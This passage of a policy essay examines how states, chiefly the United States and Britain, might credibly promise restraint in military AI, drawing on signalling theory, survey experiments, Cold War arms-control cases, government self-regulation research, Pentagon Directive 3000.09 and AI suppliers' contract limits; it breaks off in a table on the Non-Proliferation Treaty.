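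Politicians seem to respond to costly signals too. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon) found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a leader's resolve. But these experiments are about threats, and promises of restraint work differently. A costly enough signal may deter a state that is bluffing about war, because it doesn't want to fight, but a state that is only pretending to be restrained may have strong reasons to keep sending such signals.

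### Why an aggressive state would pay too

Suppose that reassuring a rival would prevent a war in which a state would lose 10. A restrained state would accept any sunk cost below 10 to reassure the rival. An aggressive state that gains just as much from preventing the war would do the same. Both would scrap an AI programme worth 8, and neither would scrap one worth 12, so the rival cannot tell from the decision whether the state is restrained or aggressive.

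Patell and Guest model a worse case, in which an aggressive state that avoids war now also gets a chance to dominate its rival later. If that chance is worth another 20, the aggressive state would accept a loss of up to 30. A loss of 12 would then deter only the honest state. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state incurs them whether or not it keeps its word.

Tying hands can work because the state bears the cost only if it breaks its promise. If an aggressive state would gain 20 by breaking the promise but lose 25, it will keep it. Peaceful and aggressive states would then both make the promise, so the rival couldn't tell them apart, but it could believe the promise without believing that the state was peaceful. The same is true of reducible costs, provided the state would forfeit more by breaking the promise than it could gain.

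A state can also reveal its intentions by giving up something that an aggressor would value more. An AI system for shutting down another country's power grid is worth little to a government that never plans to strike first, and a lot to one that does. If the first government would lose 3 units of value by giving up the system, the second would lose 15, and each would gain 10 from reassuring its rivals, only the first will give it up. But an aggressor would also give up the system if it could easily rebuild it or expected to gain enough by other means.

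A government that limits only its civilian AI reveals little to rivals about whether it is peaceful or aggressive. Testing requirements for welfare software, for example, burden both kinds of government about equally. Limits on offensive military and intelligence systems would reveal the most, but exemption clauses leave those systems out.

### A promise not to threaten other states' survival

*Demonstrating Restraint* applies these ideas to an extreme scenario in which the United States acquires AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, well before any other country does. Such AI might let the United States design new weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or even escape nuclear retaliation, and so gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way indefinitely. Patell and Guest worry that a rival might fear this enough to attack first, even at the risk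 of nuclear war. They don't claim that such an advantage is possible.

A promise not to threaten other states' survival is much narrower than AI agreements in general. A state could keep it and still spy with AI or let a drone fire without human approval. The temptation to break it is also unusually large. A penalty too weak to stop a government from seizing lasting dominance might still stop it from skipping a human check in air defence, so doubts about weak penalties for breaking this promise do not automatically apply to more ordinary ones.

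Patell and Guest focus on the American government, even though companies are building the most capable American models, because the government could buy a company's technology and rivals may assume the two have closer ties than they do. They cite research by Xiao showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI developer, as an extension of American state power.

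The power shift problem is severe in this scenario. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other governments usually punish a breach in later dealings, but a dominant country might no longer need their cooperation. A cash deposit may not be much of a deterrent either, since powerful AI could make the country rich enough to forfeit it.

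Even a sincere promise can fail to reassure a rival, because decision-makers or their aims may change. This is the type shift problem. Suppose a preventive war would cost the rival 10 and American domination would cost it 100. The rival does better by waiting only if it puts the chance of domination below 10%. Even if it is certain that Washington is restrained today, it will attack if it sees a 15% chance that Washington will have become aggressive by the time the United States has the advantage.

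The most complete solution would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes a later attack very difficult or impossible. The United States might build only AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when an operator asks. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to confirm that the known models were safe and that no secret ones existed. A safe model could also contribute to research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

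They also propose more modest measures that the United States could begin soon:

- **Diplomacy.** Private assurances cost almost nothing to give, but regular contact gives rivals fresh evidence about whether American aims have changed.
- **Changes to AI systems.** Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how a model should behave. Mechanisms in the chips themselves might one day prevent certain capabilities, but could take several years to develop.
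- **Appointments and internal rules.** Presidents could appoint officials with records of restraint, and agencies could limit access to any model without the usual guarantees.
- **Oversight of secret weapons.** The defence secretary can currently withhold details of some secret programmes from all but a few members of Congress and their staff. The Pentagon could give up that power for weapons derived from AI.
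- **War powers.** Congress could require a president to consult it before using force against another state, and demand earlier and wider notice of covert operations.

The last two would bind the parts of government that AI laws exempt, so they are more relevant to a rival than another rule for civilian agencies. Their wording would matter a great deal. Patell and Guest point to a 2014 war powers bill that covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week. Similar wording could miss an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. New rules could also backfire if rivals took them as a sign that AI weapons were close.

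Some of Patell and Guest's ideas are far more speculative. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. It could build "active shields", weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or a mechanism that disables its military data centres if the country strikes first. But an aggressive government might take the chips back by force, and an enemy might falsely trigger the mechanism and disarm a country that had not struck first. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would agree to anything like this today.

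They are more hopeful about rivals that are uncertain. A rival that is sure the advantage is possible, and sure the United States will get it, can wait only if it puts the chance of American aggression at 10% or less. A rival that thinks each of those is only 50% likely can tolerate a 40% chance of aggression, because 50% × 50% × 40% is 10%. American measures that lowered this second rival's estimate of aggression from 50% to 40% would then be enough to prevent a war.

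Patell and Guest consider this kind of uncertainty more realistic and add that a rival may need reassurance only until it catches up. But the result also depends on how much worse the rival considers domination than war. If it considers domination 100 times as bad as a preventive war, instead of 10 times, the uncertain rival could tolerate only a 4% chance of aggression.

### Do people believe assurances and punish broken ones?

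Much of this depends on reputation, which researchers have tested in surveys. In May 2024, Takei (*International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, 2025) asked 1,515 American adults to imagine either China or Japan announcing a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Some also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

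The broken commitment lowered China's average rating by 0.40 points and the share of people likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share likely to believe Japan fell by 5 percentage points, which could have been chance. Americans therefore seem to punish a rival's broken promise more than an ally's, which is encouraging for agreements between rivals. But they were not clearly less willing to work with either government, so the penalty may mostly be a lower opinion of the government that broke its promise.

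*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports a March 2018 experiment on whether a record of restraint makes a new assurance more believable. The researchers gave 1,028 Americans a scenario in which China demanded that the United States recognise China's claim to islands that Japan administers, and promised peaceful relations in return. In one version, China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam for more.

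The better record made China's assurance more believable by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and made people about 13% less willing to resist its demand. The effect on belief is real but small, since the record explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. Takei notes that China had also behaved more aggressively in the version with the worse record, so people may have been reacting to that as well as to the broken deal. Takei's own experiment avoids this problem by keeping the buildup the same for everyone.

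Cebul and colleagues also varied which side had military superiority in the region. Chinese superiority made China's threats about 0.40 points more believable but its assurances 0.18 points less believable. A large lead in military AI may likewise make a country's threats more believable and its promises less so.

Evidence is mixed on whether the public punishes leaders who break a promise of restraint. Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, found that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), which repeated the experiment in mid-2021, found no such effect, although people still punished a president who backed out of a military commitment. Leaders may therefore find it easier to bind themselves with a threat than with a promise of restraint.

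Foreigners also have to notice that the leader is constrained. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who either made no threat against a US military base or made one and failed to carry it out. The share who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was about the same for a dictator as for an elected leader, which weakens the common view that only democracies can constrain themselves in this way.

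All the surveys of the public used American participants, who had nothing to lose by trusting the wrong country. None of the experiments tested how people would react if a foreign government passed a law to limit its own army's AI. The experiments show that past behaviour can affect beliefs about later promises, but they can't show whether a Chinese or Russian defence ministry would change its plans because of an American statute.

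### What happened when states went first

Cold War and later arms control offers a harsher test, because governments had to act on what they believed. In five well-known cases, a state announced a limit on its own weapons before its rivals had agreed to match it. The table also includes the treaty that followed the first:

| Case | Cost paid | Could others check? | Response | Later compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
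| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | An arsenal of doubtful military value | The destruction of stocks, but not secret work | Soviet support for a treaty | The army destroyed its stocks, but the CIA kept some toxin |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The right to make or keep such weapons | No, it had no inspections | Wide membership | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Soviet nuclear test halt, 1958 | A pause just after a series of tests | Large tests, but not all small underground ones | A three-way halt from that November | Soviet tests resumed in 1961 |
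| Soviet nuclear test halt, 1985 | About 19 months without tests | Mostly, with help from foreign instruments from 1986 | Continued American tests | The halt held until February 1987 |
| US presidential nuclear initiative, 1991 | Thousands of short-range warheads of declining value | Some withdrawals, but with no agreed inspections | Matching Soviet pledges within eight days | The US carried out its main cuts; Russia's record is in dispute |
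| US halt to destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | Tests it had little need to repeat | Yes, by tracking debris | Similar pledges from nearly 40 countries, but not China, India or Russia | No known American breach in the first three years |

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons, and feared they could become a cheap weapon for smaller states. The United States was therefore giving up little, and an aggressive government might have made the same decision. In 1971 Moscow dropped its demand that any treaty also cover chemical weapons, which removed an obstacle to the Biological Weapons Convention. Nixon's decision probably made the treaty easier to reach.

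American restraint doesn't seem to have convinced the people running the Soviet biological weapons programme. Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Moscow set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly developed biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

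Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he visited their sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. He had an obvious motive to say this, because it helped justify his own work. But if he was telling the truth, a real act of restraint had failed for 22 years to persuade one of the people whose beliefs mattered most, and a visit persuaded him within days.

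The two Soviet test halts had nearly opposite results. When the Soviet Union announced the first in 1958, the United States and Britain dismissed it as propaganda and finished their own tests, but all three countries then stopped for nearly three years. The Soviet Union broke the halt in September 1961 with a large series of tests that must have taken months to prepare. In March 1962, President John F. Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. A broken pause can therefore leave a rival more suspicious than no pause would have.

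Mikhail Gorbachev gave up more when he halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, because the United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt. He also let American scientists install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. President Ronald Reagan's administration still refused to join, arguing that the Soviet Union had just finished its own tests and that the United States needed to continue testing. The House of Representatives voted in 1986 for a conditional halt to most American tests, but Congress later dropped it. Restraint may therefore win over some members of a rival government without changing its policy.

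The best evidence for going first is President George H. W. Bush's announcement on September 27, 1991. He pledged to destroy US ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from US ships. Gorbachev made similar pledges on October 5, far sooner than the two sides could have negotiated a treaty. But a failed coup in Moscow that August had left both governments worried about who controlled Soviet warheads, so Gorbachev had good reasons of his own to withdraw them. Washington has since accused Russia of not keeping all its pledges, which Russia denies, and without agreed inspections neither can settle the matter.

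The United States gave up little when it pledged in 2022 not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. It had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, and it depends heavily on satellites that debris could damage. The pledge's main effect was to attract countries that had little interest in such tests. It also left the United States free to develop anti-satellite weapons and test them without hitting anything. An AI pledge that banned one conspicuous use and exempted the rest might likewise attract signatures but do little to change what rivals believe.

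A handful of famous cases can't show how often restraint works. People tend to remember dramatic offers, and rivals may have ignored many smaller ones that left little trace. Governments also usually choose to give up weapons they can do without. Even when a rival reciprocated, it may have been acting in its own interests rather than because it had changed its beliefs about the other side. Still, the 1991 initiatives show that a rival can answer restraint quickly without a treaty, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that neither restraint nor a signed treaty guarantees compliance.

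Biological weapons are probably the closest of these cases to AI, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons and outsiders can't easily tell which. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. The quantity was tiny next to the Soviet programme, but the episode is a warning that part of a government may not carry out even a clear order from its president.

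## Can a government enforce AI rules against itself?

Nixon could order the CIA to destroy its toxin, but he had no inspector to check that it did. A limit on military AI could fail in the same way if an agency ignored it. It could also fail if the president or prime minister who announced it no longer wanted to keep it. A leader can dismiss officials who ignore the limit, but only another institution, such as a court or a legislature, can stop a leader who abandons it. Research on how governments regulate themselves covers both problems, though mostly outside the military.

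### One agency against another

In *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977), the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal were pessimistic about policies that work only if one government agency changes the behaviour of another. A regulator can fine a company and may even be able to close it, but a government agency has allies in the legislature and the courts who can easily win it an exemption. Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", so people who want strict rules may have to leave the work to the private sector, which few governments would accept for an army.

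The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, became the standard example. A court stopped it from finishing the Tellico Dam because the dam threatened an endangered fish, and in 1978 the Supreme Court agreed. Congress then exempted the project from the law protecting the fish, and the authority finished the dam.

We can't tell from one dam how common this is. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, made the first large comparison of how public agencies and private firms obey the same rules. In their simple model, a facility complies if doing so costs less than the penalty it expects for a violation. A public agency pays more to comply because its managers have to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. It is also less likely to be punished because it has a better chance of overturning a penalty on appeal.

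Suppose, for illustration, that a filter costs 5 and the fine for not having one is 12. A firm with a 50% chance of being fined expects to lose 6 without the filter, so it buys one. A public plant has to spend another 1 on winning political support, which raises its cost to 6. If its chance of being fined is only 40%, it expects to lose 4.8 without the filter, so it doesn't buy one. The fine would have to exceed 15 for the filter to be worth buying, and the regulator may hesitate to impose a fine that taxpayers would pay.

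Konisky and Teodoro tested the model on nearly every US facility of three kinds. Their air pollution records covered 3,102 power plants (11% publicly owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% publicly owned) from 2000 to 2011. Their drinking water records covered 4,277 utilities (89% publicly owned) that each served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. To compare similar facilities, they adjusted for size, earlier violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years, among other things.

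| What they measured | Facilities | Result for public facilities compared with private ones | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any air violation in a year | Power plants and hospitals | 1 percentage point more likely, or about 9% above the average | No |
| Serious air violation in a year | Power plants and hospitals | 1 percentage point more likely, or about 20% above the average | No |
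| Health violations | Water utilities | 0.02 more a year, or 14% above the average | No |
| Testing and reporting violations | Water utilities | 0.18 more a year, or 29% above the average | No |
| Fine after an air violation | Power plants and hospitals | About 20% less likely | No |
| Formal action after a water violation | Water utilities | 3% less likely | Yes |

Public power plants and hospitals were almost as likely as private ones to receive some kind of sanction, such as a warning. The main difference was that they were fined less often. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air analysis to every kind of large facility, public ones still had more violations, but the difference could have been due to chance. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Public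 hospitals, for example, may treat patients whom private ones turn away and have less money left for repairs.

These gaps are real but modest. In an average year only about 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking the air rules, so Wilson and Rachal's word "incompatible" looks too strong. The biggest relative gap among the violations is in procedure, and it is the most relevant to AI because rules on military AI also consist largely of tests, reviews and records. A utility can breach a pollution limit because its river is dirty, but if it doesn't take a water sample or report the result, its managers are usually at fault.

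It is uncertain whether armies would comply better or worse than water utilities. Armies have stricter discipline, but the utilities had an outside regulator, a public database of violations and customers who could taste problems with the water. Konisky and Teodoro also assume in their model that the regulator knows about every violation, which would be an unreasonable assumption for a secret weapons programme.

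American nuclear weapons plants give some idea of what happens without those advantages. In June 1989, FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, over environmental crimes. The Department of Energy owned the plant and a company, Rockwell, ran it. Rockwell pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged nobody at the department. It took a scandal for Congress to change the law in 1992 so that states could fine federal facilities for mishandling hazardous waste, but the change shows that a legislature can remove some of the protection agencies have.

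### Law without an enforcer

Those who want states to bind themselves first usually assume that domestic law constrains a government more firmly than a treaty does. Goldsmith and Levinson (2009), in *Law for States*, doubt that the difference is as large as lawyers think. Ordinary law works because the state can enforce it against the people who break it. International law and constitutional law both try to bind the state itself, and no police force above the state enforces either one. A supreme court has no army or treasury, so a government obeys it only if somebody with power wants it obeyed. Statutes that regulate officials are an intermediate case, since a legislature can settle what they mean, but they too depend on the state to punish itself.

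James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, worried that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority. His answer was to give each branch of government reasons to resist the others.

Much of the obedience that followed may have required little sacrifice from the government. Goldsmith and Levinson write that many constitutional rules "lock doors that powerful political actors do not much care about opening". They point out that the Supreme Court has seldom opposed a dominant national majority and is cautious about intervening in foreign affairs. A law against letting software launch nuclear weapons might be one of these rules, lasting mainly because no president wanted to break it.

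Some rules hold even when they are inconvenient. Popular presidents leave office after two terms, and large states accept having the same number of senators as small ones. One explanation is that parties take turns in power. Democrats who suppressed Republican speech could expect the same treatment after losing an election, so both parties gain by leaving speech alone. Courts help by publicly announcing when someone has broken a rule, so everyone else knows when to react.

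This explanation is discouraging for a foreign rival. Each American party has reason to fear that the other will use AI to spy on its supporters, so both may defend a limit on domestic surveillance. But neither party expects the other to attack it with weapons, so neither has a similar self-interest in defending a limit on weapons aimed at foreigners, which is the limit a rival would care about most.

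The social theorist Jon Elster similarly changed his mind. In 1979 he compared constitutions to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he withdrew much of the comparison, arguing that the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind their opponents or successors rather than themselves, and that a society has no one outside it to keep it bound.

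Elster's point that such laws may bind a government's successors rather than the government itself matters less to other states than to political theorists. If a president's AI law constrains the next president, a rival state that fears the next president benefits just as much, whatever the motive for the law. The lack of an outside enforcer is the harder problem, since a legislature that can pass such a law can also repeal it.

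In their later book *The Executive Unbound*, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that politics and public opinion restrain American presidents far more than law does. Huq (2012), reviewing the book, responded with an example from the 2008 financial crisis. Officials believed the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson got down on one knee to ask the Speaker of the House for Congress's help. Even in an emergency, the most powerful executive officials did not simply ignore the law. But Paulson also needed hundreds of billions of dollars that only Congress could provide. A defence secretary who wanted to remove a human check from a targeting system would need far less money, and might already have it.

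### Inspectors, courts, publicity and money

If no higher authority can enforce rules against a state, institutions inside it have to. Four kinds of institutions have at times restrained American security agencies, though each had gaps.

Inspectors can enter even very secret places. In the 1990s, former workers at Area 51, the Air Force base near Groom Lake in Nevada, sued, alleging that it had burned toxic waste in open pits. The Environmental Protection Agency then inspected the base. When a judge ruled that the law required the results to be public, President Bill Clinton exempted the base from that requirement. The inspection may have made the base safer, but people outside the government could not learn what it had found.

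Inspectors also find problems that agencies miss in their own work. Congress ordered an audit of the FBI's national security letters, which demand customers' records from banks and telephone companies without a judge's approval. The FBI had identified 26 possible violations over three years. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 22 more after checking 293 letters, a small sample of those the FBI had used to make more than 140,000 requests.

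Courts can restrain an intelligence agency if they know what it is doing. In 2009 the National Security Agency told the secret court that oversees its surveillance that it had been searching Americans' telephone records in ways the court had forbidden. Of nearly 18,000 numbers on one watch list, fewer than 2,000 had met the court's standard. For several months the court made the agency seek approval for individual searches. The court stepped in only after more than two years of violations, when the agency reported itself.

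**Publicity** had more effect than the court, which let the programme continue. Most Americans did not know the programme existed until Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about it in 2013. Two years later an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The leak gave an ordinary court and the legislature evidence to act on, but no government can promise a rival that somebody will leak.

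Money is the most direct form of control. Congress cut off funds for American combat in Indochina from August 15, 1973, and the bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. In 2003 it also closed Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data, but parts of that work moved to the NSA under other names. A software project is easier to hide this way than an air campaign, and military AI will often be closer to a software project.

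These institutions can enforce a rule only while leaders let them work. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. That May, Hegseth roughly halved the Pentagon office that independently tests new weapons. Both steps left the rules on AI in place but reduced the number of people who might notice a breach.

A leader may still have good reasons to strengthen checks on their own power. In *The Credible Executive*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) considered a well-meaning president who is denied powers because voters and legislators can't tell that president from a dangerous one. They suggested that such a president could earn trust by setting up independent commissions, appointing members of the other party, committing to act with other countries, making decisions more openly or accepting strict liability for abuses. Under strict liability, the government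 would have to pay the victims of a mistaken AI-assisted strike even if no one proved negligence.

Each of these devices takes some control away from the president, which is also why it can be persuasive. But Posner and Vermeule were writing about trust at home. A commission of retired generals from both parties might satisfy Congress but not a Chinese official, who might see only Americans checking other Americans. Of the devices Posner and Vermeule list, only committing to act with other countries gives those countries some of the control.

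### The Pentagon's own rules

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so the directive does not require a human to approve each target.

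Its strength is more in its procedure. Before the Pentagon formally develops certain autonomous weapons, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them, and a similar group must approve them again before they reach the troops. The reviewers check, among other things, that the system has passed realistic tests, that it can stop or ask for instructions if it can't complete an attack within set limits of time and place, and that lawyers have approved it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy defence secretary can waive it for others in cases of urgent military need.

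The reviewers and the official who grants waivers all work in the Pentagon. In Konisky and Teodoro's terms, the regulator and the regulated share a budget, a mission and a boss. The advantages are that the reviewers understand the weapons and hold the necessary clearances. The review process probably works well against a careless programme manager, but it would do little to stop a defence secretary who wanted a weapon quickly.

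Congress has added two checks. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive. A 2024 law requires yearly reports until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons have passed the senior review and which have received waivers. Legislators should learn of a waiver, though perhaps months later, but a foreign government may never do so. Neither law stops the Pentagon from changing the directive, which Trump ordered it to do in June 2026.

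The rules for the rest of the national security system were even easier to change. In October 2024, the Biden administration published a framework for the AI systems that its civilian rules exempted. It prohibited some uses, including removing humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, it required risk assessments, testing, human oversight and yearly inventories. However, an agency's chief AI officer could waive some requirements and report the waiver within the executive branch.

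The framework is a good answer to critics who think an exemption clause leaves government AI without rules, since the government wrote separate rules and made them public. But it had no court, outside inspector or statute behind it. On his first day in office, Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the framework, and three days later he ordered a review of everything done under that order. This did not in itself cancel the framework, but it gave any rival reassured in October reason to worry again in January.

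| Rule | Who can change it? | Who is likely to learn of a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon's leaders, who must then tell Congress | Pentagon reviewers and, through yearly reports, the defence committees |
| October 2024 framework | The president | Agency AI officers and White House staff |
| British defence ministry's AI policies | The ministry | Ministry officials, and Parliament if they tell it |
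| A supplier's contract limits | Both parties, although the government can usually end the contract | The users, and the supplier if it can see how they use the system |

### Britain's promise and its targeting web

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has gone further than Trump or Xi in calling for human control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on November 30, 2026, he urged countries to agree that humans must always keep that control. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which is the reverse of the order implied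 by the precondition claim.

Burnham was mainly warning about AI that improves itself without human direction, and a government could prevent that and still automate much of its army. But "always" allows no exceptions, and other countries will probably compare it with what the British armed forces do.

The UK Ministry of Defence is building a Digital Targeting Web, which will connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces can find and strike targets faster. The first parts were due in 2026. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, the web will be a series of connected systems, with two parts of the ministry in charge. In its *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the ministry asks industry to help the forces make decisions faster and to let data "move freely" between them. In January the ministry also gave 26 companies four-year contracts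 under a related army programme called Asgard, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Critics told the magazine that faster targeting would lead to more civilian deaths.

The ministry says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, and that systems which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". *Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls this "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is a little harsh, because an air-defence gun and a long-range missile plausibly do need different kinds of supervision. But the phrase has the same weakness as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels". The ministry decides what suits the context, so it would be hard to prove that it had broken its own rule.

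The targeting web's structure adds to the difficulty. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes it as a superstructure linking land, sea and air forces, whose success will depend partly on trust and on getting organisations to work together. If one company's software spots a vehicle, another's ranks it as a target and an officer approves the strike, a reviewer who examined each program separately could miss an error caused by the way they interact.

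The ministry mostly oversees its own use of AI. A directive from November 2024 requires its branches to assess the ethical risks of AI and appoint senior officers responsible for it. The ministry also has an AI ethics advisory panel that includes outside experts, but its 2022 policy on AI described the panel as having no formal power over decisions.

A reply to a freedom of information request in November 2026 suggests that record-keeping may be weak too. The ministry does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI output (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). It may keep much more careful records of software that picks targets, which is very different from a chatbot that helps write a briefing. Still, an inspector can't audit records that nobody made, and the Manchester Compact would ask governments to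 disclose risks and incidents.

Britain also depends on other countries for some of its military AI. In August, Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train its systems on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI, and warn that without these measures rapid investment could undermine security. They also report worries in Westminster that the United States could switch off technology Britain relies on. Whether Britain can keep a promise about human control may therefore depend partly on American design choices that Parliament can't inspect.

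Burnham could make the promise more believable without waiting for the G20. The government could let an independent body with security clearance examine the targeting web, require it to report incidents to a parliamentary committee, and put both duties into law. That would apply two of the Compact's four subjects to the part of the state most able to avoid them. Other countries would still have to rely on British inspectors, but those inspectors would no longer answer to the ministry they inspect.

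### Can a supplier bind a state?

Governments buy much of their best AI from companies, which can write limits on its use into their contracts. In principle, a supplier could then hold a government to those limits, much like the sailors in Elster's account of Ulysses, who kept him tied to the mast. The supplier is outside the government, may be able to see how officials use its model, and can withdraw the model if they break the terms.

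The Pentagon's break with Anthropic over such limits in February 2026 showed how weak this protection can be. Besides cutting the company off, the Pentagon threatened to use an emergency production law to force it to cooperate. Within a day of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. A supplier has little power to punish a customer that can replace it so quickly. It would have more power if its model were much better than any rival's, or if all the leading companies insisted on the same terms.

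Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against the company, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second supply chain designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither court was deciding whether the Pentagon had to accept limits on autonomous weapons, and the California judge recognised that the Pentagon was free to buy from another company. Courts may be able to protect a company that refuses to drop its terms, but this would not make the government accept them.

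OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes similar limits in the company's own contract: the Pentagon may not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. The contract passages that OpenAI published in February were less absolute. They ruled out using the technology to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause forbids little if policy doesn't require such control, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgement.

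The published text also cited the directive by its January 2023 date, and OpenAI argued that later policy changes would therefore not loosen the contract. The order to rewrite the directive could test that reading. If the Pentagon dropped a requirement and then used OpenAI's models without meeting it, the two sides might disagree about whether the contract referred to the policy at the time of signing or at the time of use. An American supplier that won such a dispute could normally expect money rather than a court order telling the armed forces to stop. The government can also end most of its contracts at its convenience.

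OpenAI's technical arrangements may matter more than its wording. The company said in February that it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. If that works as described, it has some chance of noticing a forbidden use and could make its models refuse it. A supplier that hands over a copy of a model to run on a classified network knows much less about how the model is used. But a company that discovered a breach might be legally barred from revealing it, and would risk losing a valuable customer by complaining.

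Contract terms also work only if the people using the system follow them. In the 2026 war in Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab. Cole and Wilkinson write that an algorithm reportedly identified the target and that human oversight failed to catch the error, which allegedly came from out-of-date data. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that some staff at the command responsible had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system. Officials also said it was not uncommon for users of such tools to develop working understandings that differed from the contract. These are second-hand accounts of what unnamed officials said. Human involvement, which the Shenzhen understanding would require, did not prevent the strike.

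OpenAI doesn't want to rely on contracts alone. It says companies should inform decisions about military AI but not make them alone, and it supports laws on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk uses. It has commercial reasons to support such laws, since they would also bind its competitors, but a law would indeed be harder to escape than a contract. For a foreign government, a supplier's limits are most useful as a warning, because a public dispute over them can reveal what a quiet change to the contract would have hidden.

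## Do rules hold when government uses are left out?

Governments have seldom waited for domestic laws of that kind before making treaties. Some of the most widely joined arms control agreements exempt certain states or military uses. If a treaty could be credible only once such laws were in place, nobody should have trusted these agreements. The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties are the closest comparisons with AI because they also cover technology with large civilian uses.

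### Unequal duties in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, divides its members into two groups. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States count as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Many of the treaty's rules depend on safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

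| | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No ban on having them, but a duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith and not to help others get them | Banned |
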